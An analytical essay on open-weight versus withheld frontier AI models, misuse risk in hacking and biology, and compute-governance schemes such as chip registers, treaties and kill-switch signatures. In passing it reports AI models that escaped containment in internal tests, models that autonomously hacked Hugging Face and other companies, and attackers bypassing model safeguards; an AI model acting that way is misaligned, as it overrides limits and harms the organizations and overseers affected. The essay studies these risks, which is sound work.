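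If Chinese companies stopped publishing tomorrow, people would keep the copies they have, but those copies would become outdated and the best new open model would be Amazon's. On Raschka's figures, that would widen the gap from about three months to about six, which would set open models back but not end them. The best alternative to the Chinese models was weaker still until Amazon published Ergo on December 1.

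Amazon is an odd company to rely on for decentralization, however, because it is one of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute. It also rents out chips, so it benefits from a free model that needs a lot of them. Ergo is still useful to the people who download it, but competition in model weights may depend on a giant that profits from its position in data centres.

Krywko quotes OpenAI's Dean Ball as warning that a world dominated by open models could lead to "full AI communism", which he called "a dystopian hellscape". The phrase is exaggerated, and Ball's employer would lose money in such a world. But somebody has to pay for training, and a company that can't charge for its weights has to earn the money elsewhere or get it from a government. Verdon ought to dislike a state-funded open model nearly as much as a state-controlled closed one.

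### Models that stay inside the laboratories

Raschka compared open models with publicly available closed ones, and noted that the laboratories making the closed models may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If Anthropic had a model as capable as Fable 5.1 three months before releasing it, Kimi K3.1 Pro is six months behind instead of three. If these laboratories stopped releasing models, open models would soon overtake the best public closed one and the measured gap would vanish, even if the private models were far ahead.

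Leading AI companies may be starting to keep their most capable models to themselves. On November 24, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believe anyone can safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Axios that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell, and that these models are difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Staff are arguing about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some want to stop training new ones.

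The sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But there is public evidence that the private models are very strong. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years.

Six days after the Axios story, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" because its misuse filters weren't good enough for more capable models, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The release pause is separate from the delay in training Anthropic's next model. It has no fixed length, and Anthropic will judge when its filters are ready.

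Anthropic had kept a model to itself before. In August it disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", somewhat better than its best released model, which its staff used heavily for coding and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company said it routinely trains exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release. That is believable, but its staff still had a better model to work with than its customers did.

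An accelerationist would see the pause as the start of the capability gap that Verdon fears, because a company that keeps its best model and sells a weaker one creates such a gap on purpose. Howard predicted in 2023 that safety rules would push developers to do this, though no law forced Anthropic to.

Some safety advocates also object to laboratories keeping models to themselves, partly because exclusive access is one way a small group could seize power. They add that a model can do damage without being sold. Unreleased models carried out the summer's best-known break-in, at Hugging Face. A laboratory that stops selling a model but lets thousands of copies write its code and design its successor has addressed misuse by customers but not misalignment. Accelerationists mostly want such models released, while these safety advocates want inspectors sent into the laboratories.

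The laboratories accept part of this. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. Anthropic says it limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring, and will try waiting two weeks before using new frontier models to help develop later ones. The outside evaluators it promised in September now include METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. OpenAI told Axios that it has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

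Inspection may catch a company misusing its model, or a model misbehaving, but it doesn't give anyone else access to the model. Some insiders told Axios that companies could keep the most capable models to themselves and let the public benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. A hospital might then get a new drug from a model without being able to ask it a question. This would spread the benefits of AI without narrowing the gap in power, and rivals would have fewer of the models' answers to learn from.

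Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that open models have caught up too quickly for withholding models to work. Anthropic's experience supports this. In April it restricted Mythos Preview, its first model that could build sophisticated hacking tools by itself, to selected defenders. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post on Anthropic's website, reported that Zhipu had published a model with similar abilities. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has some reason to play up the danger of Zhipu's model, but Epoch AI's figure for the gap in hacking ability is only a month or two longer.

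So far, withholding a model has given its developer a lead of months. The lead would be longer if private models sped up research, or if Chinese companies stopped releasing model weights. Anthropic could also narrow the gap by letting independent researchers use its strongest models on its own servers, as it let the selected defenders use Mythos Preview. Accelerationists would still complain that Anthropic picks the researchers, as would Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, who want several independent parties to have access.

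## Whether wider access to powerful AI makes people safer

Accelerationists see laboratories that keep their best models to themselves as a small group that nobody else can check, while safety advocates see GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, as a hacking tool that nobody can take back. Simple arithmetic shows how both can be right.

Suppose 11 people or organizations hold a powerful AI, and each has a 10% chance of using it to do serious harm, independently of the others. The chance that exactly k of them do so is:

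P(k) = C(11, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹¹⁻ᵏ

C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick k holders out of 11. The danger to everyone else depends on how many bad holders it takes to cause the harm.

| What the harm requires | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|
| A majority, meaning at least six of the 11 | 0.03% |
| The sole holder, if only one exists | 10% |
| Any one of the 11 | 69% |

The majority figure is the sum of P(6) to P(11), and the last figure is 1 − 0.9¹¹.

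Taking over a country is close to the majority case, because a would-be ruler has to overcome everyone else, who can resist if their AI is about as good. Going from one holder to 11 cuts that risk more than 300-fold. But one person can release a dangerous virus alone, and the same change makes that kind of disaster about seven times as likely. Verdon's comparison with quantum error correction assumes the majority case, while most safety rules address harms that one person can cause.

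Howard wrote in 2023 that "most people are not Bad Guys", and that most would use powerful AI to create and protect. He is surely right, and that settles the question when safety depends on what most users do. It helps much less when one person could cause a catastrophe. If only one user in a million wants to cause one, a hundred million users include about a hundred such people.

### Holders who are alike, and defenders who respond

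The 0.03% figure depends on the holders failing independently. Suppose that all 11 run the same open model, and that there is a 5% chance it contains a hidden flaw that makes every copy do harm at once. Even if each holder's overall risk stays at 10%, the chance of a bad majority rises to about 5%, roughly 170 times what it was. The chance of at least one bad holder falls to 48%, because failures now tend to happen together. The more alike the holders are, the closer both figures get to 10%, as if there were only one holder.

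Open models can spread the same flaws widely or make AI behaviour more varied. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, warn that a flaw in a few popular base models would spread to the many applications built on them. The warning carries some weight because the Chinese developer Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, co-wrote the framework and published GLM-5.3. By contrast, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that people adapt open models in many different ways, which should make their behaviour more varied than if everybody used one closed model. But adapting a model to a new language probably changes its style more than its deepest flaws.

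Defenders change the result more than anything else. If they stop nine attacks in ten, the chance that at least one of the 11 holders succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹¹, or about 10%, which is roughly the risk from a sole holder whom nobody can resist. With 1,000 holders they would have to stop about 99.9% of attacks to do as well. So the argument comes down to how good defence is, and that differs a lot from one harm to another:

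| Harm | Bad holders needed | How other people can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Seizing a country | Many, unless one has far better AI | Refuse, resist or vote against it |
| Breaking into computers | One | Install a fix, often after some weeks |
| Spreading a pathogen | One | Filter air, wear masks, wait for a vaccine |
| Making fake sexual images of a real person | One | Take down copies that have already spread |

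### The marginal risk test

Asking whether an open model could help a criminal isn't very informative, since a search engine could too. Kapoor and colleagues proposed looking at marginal risk, which is the extra danger that open models add to what people could already do with closed models or older tools. An analyst has to do six things:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
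2. Describe how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Show evidence that open models make the harm worse.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six were incomplete. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because they knew of no evidence in early 2024 that malicious users had succeeded at this with open models, and they thought defenders had better access to their own systems than attackers did. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images, which already had real victims. People could retrain open image models to depict a specific person, and then anybody could use the result, in some cases on a phone.

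The first of those judgements is much less convincing now. It rested on the assumption that better models wouldn't greatly change the balance between attack and defence, but open models can now build sophisticated hacking tools. The test is still useful, though Kapoor and colleagues say it isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. It leaves out the benefits of release and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

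Developers have since measured marginal risk. Before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested how dangerous the model could become if someone tampered with it. On questions about hands-on biological work, the model scored just 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. gpt-oss-120b therefore added little risk, mainly because other companies had already released models with the same knowledge.

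The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the effect of Beam, a recent open model, as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control. Its developers compared Beam's biological abilities with those of 12 other open models, including GLM-5.3. If every new open model is only 5% more dangerous than the best one before it, every developer can truthfully call the addition small, but the danger will have roughly doubled after 15 releases. Beam's developers are still right to make this comparison, because withholding Beam would not remove GLM-5.3 from anyone's computer. But a government can't use it to judge whether the whole series of releases made people safer.

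### Software flaws found by AI

Cybersecurity has the most evidence because researchers catalogue publicly known flaws and track which ones attackers use. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 new flaws in 2026 by November 13, compared with another tracker's count of about 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search code for flaws.

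Attackers are using new flaws far more slowly than researchers are finding them. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), VulnCheck traced 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI's help and could confirm attacks on only 14, or 1.3%. The share for all flaws was 1.4%, and it was still about that in November. Cisco's researchers found that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the American government's list of exploited flaws rose 37% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Microsoft published 1,415 security advisories in October, and attackers had already used one of the flaws they described.

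However, the number of attacks can grow even when the percentage is low, and other measures have worsened. Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that Google's threat researchers counted more exploited flaws in eight months of 2026 than in all of 2025. Verizon's 2026 study of more than 22,000 breaches found that 31% began with a known flaw, according to Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In*.

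| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws (Google) | 127 in all of 2025 | 141 from January to August 2026 |
| Median time from publication to known attack (VulnCheck) | 120 days in 2025 | 80 days in the first half of 2026 |
| Flaws on the government's exploited list that organizations fully fixed (Verizon) | 38% | 26% |

Google's figures work out to about 210 exploited flaws a year, two thirds more than in 2025. That is a serious increase, but smaller than the increase in discoveries. The faster attacks matter because Verizon put the median time to install a fix at 43 days. Going by the medians, a typical organization still installs the fix before the attack comes, but attackers can target slower ones. Almost a quarter of the exploited flaws were attacked on or before the day they were published, too early for prompt patching to help.

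Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI mainly to study fixes. A fix shows which part of a program was broken, so finding and fixing a flaw can endanger people who are slow to install the fix. For example, an AI agent called Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of the public announcement, and five more were doing so within a week.

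Finding flaws has also become much easier than fixing them. In April Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations a strong hacking model to search important software for weaknesses. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that by early November, Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings and marked 217 as fixed. The maintainers of curl, which a huge number of other programs use to move data, had rejected 19 of 34 reports.

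That comparison is too harsh. Most of the 37,966 findings weren't public, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that the ledger covers only open source software, so outsiders can't see the flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco fix in their own products. A fairer figure is about one in eight. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported at the end of November that Anthropic had identified 5,087 flaws in 680 open source projects and confirmed fixes for 629, while fixing more than 18,000 problems in its own systems. Volunteers who maintain free software often can't keep up the way a rich company with its own engineers can, no matter whose model found the flaw.

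Anthropic has cut the time it gives software maintainers before publishing details of a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). The change makes sense if somebody else with a similar model would find the same flaw within a few weeks. But the shorter deadline is hard on volunteer maintainers with day jobs, and users still have to install a fix after it is written.

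None of these figures separates open models from closed ones, so they are evidence about AI in general. They include only confirmed attacks, not those nobody noticed. They are consistent with defenders being able to respond but often doing so too late. Garrity thinks people have overhyped the danger so far and expects access to better models to help defenders more than attackers.

### Biology

A software company can write a fix in an afternoon and send it to everyone overnight, but nobody can fix the human body that quickly. The danger that any one person could do serious harm is therefore much more frightening in biology than in software, if AI really does help amateurs do what only experts could do before.

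The largest public laboratory trial found little sign in mid-2025 that AI helped novices with biology lab work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus. A random half could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The others had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

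People with access to AI still got further on almost every intermediate step. Of these, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without AI, though that gap could be chance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong answers about materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

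Only nine people finished in all, so the trial couldn't have detected even a doubling in the main result. Its subjects were also beginners, mostly undergraduates, and a trained biologist stuck on one step might gain more from the same advice. The models it tested are now more than a year old, and companies have expressed more concern about newer closed models in their own assessments. Anthropic added stricter protections to Claude Opus 4.8 after testing it, and OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as having "High capability" in biology and chemistry, according to *BioTIER* (2026).

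Developers of open models can't block suspicious users, recall the weights or stop people removing the safeguards. Tse and colleagues therefore want them to set lower warning thresholds for dangerous abilities than developers of closed models would. That seems right for biology in particular, where the evidence that today's open models are safe comes mostly from trials of weaker ones. They add that the largest open models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and retrain, so for now the danger of their misuse comes mainly from well-funded groups.

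### Misuse of open and closed models

Most of the publicly documented hacking cases involve closed models. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations. Google has caught Chinese spies trying to bypass Gemini's safeguards to look for flaws in network equipment. The AI systems that broke into companies on their own were also closed models. *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company* (Palmer, 2026) covers OpenAI's admission that its models attacked Hugging Face, and Google said in September that Gemini had breached three companies during a security test.

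This record is biased, though. Anthropic and Google found those attackers by monitoring how people used their services, and a developer of open models has no such usage data. An attacker who runs an open model on a private machine may leave no sign that AI was involved, so a count of known cases will tend to make closed models look worse than they are. The record still shows that keeping the weights private doesn't keep a capable attacker out. Some attackers get access without an account. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes over other people's poorly protected models and uses them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency.

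The clearest documented harm from open models is still fake sexual images. Kapoor and colleagues found that developers of closed image models could enforce limits, while users of open models could easily get around them. The victims are often private individuals with no means of defending themselves. Any one person can cause this harm, and it has already happened many times, though it gets less attention in these arguments than pandemics do.

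### Whether secrecy disarms the defenders

People who favour open release reasonably reply that defenders need strong AI too, and that withholding a model may hurt them more than it hurts attackers. A spy agency or a rich criminal gang can steal a closed model, pay someone for access to it or build a rival, but a hospital's two-person IT department can't. Defenders with an open model can also run it on their own machines during an attack, without needing a company's permission to ask about malicious code. When the US government made Anthropic disable Mythos 5 in June, the selected users who were supposed to have it lost access too.

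Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turned this argument into a model. Each group finds a substitute for a withheld AI at some constant rate λ per year, so the chance that it has one after t years is:

1 − e^(−λt)

In Commey's baseline, well-funded attackers have a rate of 0.95, which means an average wait of about 13 months, and ordinary defenders have a rate of 0.70, or about 17 months. Amateur attackers have hardly any route to a substitute. After one year the position is:

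| Group | Chance of a substitute if the developer withholds the model | What immediate release adds |
|---|---|---|
| Well-funded attackers | 61% | 39 points |
| Ordinary defenders | 50% | 50 points |
| Amateur attackers | Almost 0% | Almost 100 points |

Releasing a model therefore helps defenders more than it helps spies, and it helps amateurs most of all. Advocates of openness have the better argument if the main enemy is a government or a professional gang. The third row matters most if the worry is a lone fanatic with a model that could explain how to cause a pandemic. Commey assumed these rates rather than measuring them, and each of the four release policies he compared came out best under some of his assumptions.

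One of those policies gives chosen defenders the model first and everyone else later, which is roughly what Anthropic did with Glasswing. The head start is useful only if defenders put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of that is:

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Suppose defenders take a median of 43 days, as Verdon's critics would fear from Verizon's figures, and attackers have Commey's rate of 0.95. A 30-day head start is then enough 37% of the time, a 90-day one 70%, and a six-month one 83%. The selected defenders in Glasswing had about five months before GLM-5.3 gave everyone similar abilities, so by this estimate most of them had enough time. In practice, fixes for open source software came much more slowly than that.

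Todd (2026) reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic widened the programme in October into three levels of access for different defenders. That answers part of the complaint that secrecy leaves people without the tools to defend themselves, but it does little for an overworked maintainer, who needs money or more help. An open model doesn't provide those either, unless it can write and test the fix itself.

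The claim that defenders gain too is weaker in biology. A better model could help scientists design a vaccine in days, but factories would still have to make it and nurses give it to people. Until then, people would depend on measures like the air filters and pocket testers Buterin proposes.

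## Whether dangerous AI can be limited without surveillance or monopoly

Vaccines and air filters take years to put in place, so people who think AI will soon help amateurs make a pathogen often want governments to stop anyone from building such an AI. Accelerationists argue that any limit strict enough to work would require an authority with surveillance powers more dangerous than the AI. *AI doomers will doom us*, a post on Vivek Haldar's blog, argues that officials would have to monitor every data centre and make manufacturers build chips that report suspicious training. Because people can also train AI on ordinary processors, the post argues, officials would end up policing all computing and would have to eliminate encryption.

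*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nick Bostrom, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite starting point. It compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning good for people, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom imagines that anyone could make an atomic bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and he attributes humanity's survival so far to that kind of luck.

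Bostrom hypothesizes that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless states get much better at stopping individuals before they act and at making each other cooperate. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of humanity, or a drop in world output of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. Bostrom agrees, but finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would do it and couldn't be deterred. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide, and police who stopped 99.9% of them would still miss about eight.

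Bostrom described a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone must wear a surveillance device called a freedom tag, a scenario Buterin objects to. The system would refer anything suspicious to an officer, who could send a drone or a police unit. Bostrom calculated that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world GDP.

Bostrom did not endorse global surveillance, though some critics write as if he did. He said that his paper offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments, and he called the truth of his hypothesis an open question. He warned that building such a system means building "turnkey totalitarianism", and that a world government which fell to a bad ideology might never allow an alternative. In practice, he suggested starting with narrow measures, such as tracking dangerous laboratory materials. But he also thought it unreasonable to be confident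 that the hypothesis is false, and he argued that a surveillance system might have to exist before the danger appeared, because there might be only days or hours of warning. Accelerationists have good reason to find that last argument alarming, since it justifies building the system before anyone can show that it is needed.

Bostrom also said that restricting materials works well against some threats but fails when the ingredients are everywhere. The case for a panopticon therefore depends on whether the ingredients of dangerous AI are widely available, like glass, or can be restricted, like uranium. Today the chips for a frontier model are much more like uranium.

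### The strictest draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out what a full stop would involve. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress towards AI much smarter than people, for decades if necessary. Their main numbers are:

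| Activity | Limit in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model | Illegal above 10²⁴ operations |
| Further training of a model that already exists | Illegal above 10²³ |
| Training without official approval | Allowed up to 10²² |
| Keeping a chip cluster without monitoring | Allowed up to the equivalent of 16 H100s, about $500,000 in 2025 |

The draft would ban training runs that use more than a hundredth of the compute in Biden's old reporting threshold. DeepSeek's V3 model, from December 2024, used about three times that limit. Sixteen H100 chips would take about a week to reach the level that requires approval and two years to reach the ban, so a hobbyist would be very unlikely to break the law by accident. People could keep running the models they already have, including open ones.

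Each government would have 120 days to find every larger cluster, place it in a declared facility, and hand over a register of the chips' locations, types, serial numbers and connections. Owners would keep their property but would need to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving chips. Inspectors would work on site, with cameras and power meters. A developer who wanted to train a model between the two thresholds would have to show officials all the code and data, then wait for written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.

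Under the draft, governments would also prohibit or closely monitor research into cheaper training of general-purpose AI, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and put auditors inside some organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this monitoring practical. Work on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

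The United States and China would hold the power as the first members of an executive council, which could admit others. Each of the two could veto any decision. The head of a technical body could tighten the thresholds immediately, but keeping the change beyond 30 days would require the council's agreement. Countries that refused to join would face sanctions, and then other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" their work, wording that leaves room for sabotage or force.

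This goes far beyond counting chips. An American student could break the law by publishing a better training method, and a Chinese official could stop a company in Texas from training a modest model. The surveillance would still fall short of Bostrom's panopticon, because nobody would watch people's homes or read most of their messages.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, would set the private limit lower. In *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest a limit of about eight unmonitored H100s per owner, along with a research ban. They write that they take no joy in proposing this, but argue that a limit set too low hampers a few people's projects, while one set too high kills everyone.

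Someone who shares their view of the danger should probably accept the treaty, and so might someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10%, the figure Scher and colleagues base their argument on. But anyone who puts it at 0.1% will think the treaty gives two governments a veto over science to prevent something that almost certainly won't happen.

### What a narrower check would have to see

Most people who want to monitor compute want much less than that. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for monitoring it. People can copy data and ideas for free, but chips are physical objects that officials can find, count and withhold, and only a few companies make them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues also warned that careless controls could invade privacy and concentrate power, and advised leaving small-scale computing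 alone. Richard Ngo, a co-author, criticized the safety community a few months later for seeking too much power.

A narrow scheme could work like this:

1. **The factory records each chip.** Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. The register starts there, with a serial number, a buyer and a destination.
2. **Electricity gives away the big clusters.** With cooling and other equipment, an H100 draws very roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them need as much power as a city of over 100,000 homes. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a cluster of 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult. Sixteen chips use about as much as two or three home car chargers.
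3. **The owner declares large training runs.** The declaration gives the dates, the number of chips and the total operations.
4. **Somebody checks the declaration.** Inspectors can compare it with the number of chips, the power bill and the cables. Training needs much faster connections between chips than answering users' questions does, so a data centre with slow cables can run a model but can hardly train one.

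None of this reveals what anyone asked a chatbot. A more thorough check would use fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from a file. If the file changes, the code changes, but nobody can rebuild the file from the code. The owner would log a fingerprint of each stage of the work. Inspectors would then pick some stages at random and rerun them on a sealed computer in the owner's building, which would report only whether the results matched. If the owner had faked 1% of the stages, rerunning 300 of them would expose the fraud 95% of the time.

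Chips, unlike uranium, could eventually do much of this themselves. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system, designed for ARIA, a British government research agency. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes its two main parts in detail. A small "guarantee processor" sits beside the AI chip and checks its work against a set of rules, and a secure enclosure protects both from tampering. For example, the processor could sign a statement that 5,000 chips had performed 8 × 10²⁵ operations on one model, without disclosing the model or its data. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, compares this to phones, which already block unapproved operating systems and become useless to thieves.

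The phone comparison is encouraging, but a government that wants to cheat has more money and patience than a thief. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to build a version that could withstand secret cheating by a state. Until then, a treaty would depend on inspectors visiting data centres.

### When counting chips turns into reading messages

Counting works for training because the danger is that someone will create a new model. It doesn't work once a dangerous model exists, because the same chips can write a harmless essay or plan an attack, and telling them apart requires looking at the content. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that controls on running models would be more invasive, and wrote that existing models didn't obviously need them yet. The second claim is harder to defend now that AI has begun to speed up its own development, so a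 narrow check may soon no longer be enough.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year story in which the United States and China agree to trace the world's AI chips, inspect each other's data centres and raise the permitted level of AI together. Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that its forecasters think the two countries could find 98.5% of the chips.

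*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, points out that the governments would also get physical access to nearly everything people ask AI to do, through taps on the data centres' optical cables. Services that store nothing about their users could run on chips equivalent to at most 100,000 H100s worldwide. Up to 100 million more H100 equivalents could have a weaker, probabilistic form of that protection, and up to 100 billion would have none. About 0.1% of the computing would have any such protection, and the essay finds few mechanisms in the plan to make governments honour even that. If people use AI for their businesses, politics and private troubles, this access is close to giving two governments every file on everyone's computer.

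One of the plan's authors replied that it would still work with far more private computing, and asked the critic to name a realistic alternative with less surveillance. The first part of that reply is a large concession, because it suggests that most of the monitoring isn't essential. Alexander answered the surveillance charge more generally in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, noting that companies already read people's conversations. After a shooting killed eight people in Canada in February, it emerged that about a dozen OpenAI employees had debated months earlier whether to report the killer's chats to the police.

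He is right that privacy from AI companies is already poor. But a company that reads its users' chats can't imprison them, and users can switch to another company or run an open model. Plan A would stop companies training new open models after 2030, which would gradually remove that last option.

### Buterin's weekly signatures

Buterin's emergency cut in the world's compute would not require inspecting what anyone computes. Every new industrial AI machine would contain a trusted chip that lets it keep running only if it receives signatures each week from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. Any one of the three could stop the machines by refusing to sign.

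The signatures would be the same for every machine, so the bodies couldn't keep one country's data centres running while stopping another's. Buterin likes this because a government that orders a shutdown by law usually exempts its own army. He expects the nuisance of going online every week to discourage extending the scheme to laptops.

Requiring all three signatures protects much better against a corrupt attempt to keep the machines running through a real emergency than against a corrupt attempt to stop them. Suppose each body independently has a 5% chance of having been bribed or captured. Keeping the machines running would require corrupting all three, and the chance of that is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. Someone who wanted to stop the world's AI, or threaten to, would need only one corrupt body, and the chance that at least one is corrupt is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. If two signatures out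 of three were enough, both chances would be about 0.7%. Buterin's version therefore makes sense if missing a real emergency would be far worse than a false alarm that shut down hospitals' and banks' AI for weeks.

It also has to start early, because chips that people already own have no lock. If the world's compute doubled every year and every new chip had the lock, it would take about 3.3 years for the signatures to control 90% of all compute, and about 6.6 years for 99%.

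Plan A uses a similar switch, but has rivals hold it over each other. American machines would need regular "continue" messages from China, and Chinese machines from the United States, so either country could cripple the other's computing if the other cheated. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains that the planners want such a drastic measure because a deal that slows AI research while chips accumulate leaves a huge stock of compute. If the deal then broke down, the race could be much faster than it would have been without a deal.

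The essay criticizing Plan A compares this with nuclear deterrence and finds it less stable. Radar can show that a missile is in the air, but nothing shows as clearly that a rival's AI has become dangerous, and experts would disagree about it. In one episode of the scenario, two leaders "bargain and threaten" until they settle such a disagreement. The deal is supposed to appeal to cautious governments, but it is hard to see one accepting a switch over its whole economy on those terms.

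### Cheaper training and scattered chips

All of these schemes weaken with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would then take this many after *t* years:

10²⁶ / 3ᵗ

That falls to 10²⁴ after about 4.2 years, which 16 H100s could complete in two years, and to 10²² after 8.4 years, which the same chips could complete in a week. Buterin similarly estimates that a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do now in five years. So a register of large clusters might be useful for about four years before small, unregistered clusters could produce what it was meant to catch.

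Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite another estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, by itself cut the number of operations needed by a factor of about seven.

A government could respond by lowering the chip limit every year until it reached gaming computers, but Scher and colleagues reject that as morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. It could instead restrict research, as they propose, or accept that the limit is temporary. If research restrictions prove unworkable and nobody accepts a temporary limit, Haldar is roughly right about the outcome, although it would take years longer than he implies.

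How long a limit lasts also depends on whether people can find better methods without many chips. Two participants in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement gave different opinions on this. One thought that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large-scale computing, so limits on chips would slow that progress too. The other expected researchers to discover something that could make AI superhuman on modest hardware.

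Spreading the work across many small clusters is a more immediate way to cheat. A 16-chip cluster can do about 5 × 10²³ operations a year, so 200 of them could reach 10²⁶ in a year. That would cost about $100 million, which many governments and some criminals could afford. But chips in different buildings have to exchange results over slow connections, and the largest scattered training run so far reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, according to Alexander. He adds that the planners think using ordinary devices would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers. The 200 clusters are the more realistic danger, and sales records are the best defence, because somebody has to buy the 3,200 chips.

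Tracing 98.5% of AI chips could still leave enough hidden for a large training run. If the world had chips equivalent to 20 million H100s, the missing 1.5% would equal 300,000. In one place, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about four days, but they would draw around 420 megawatts, which is hard to hide. Scattering them would make them much less useful for training. The AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, one of the planners says that a breakdown of the deal is probably the bigger risk.

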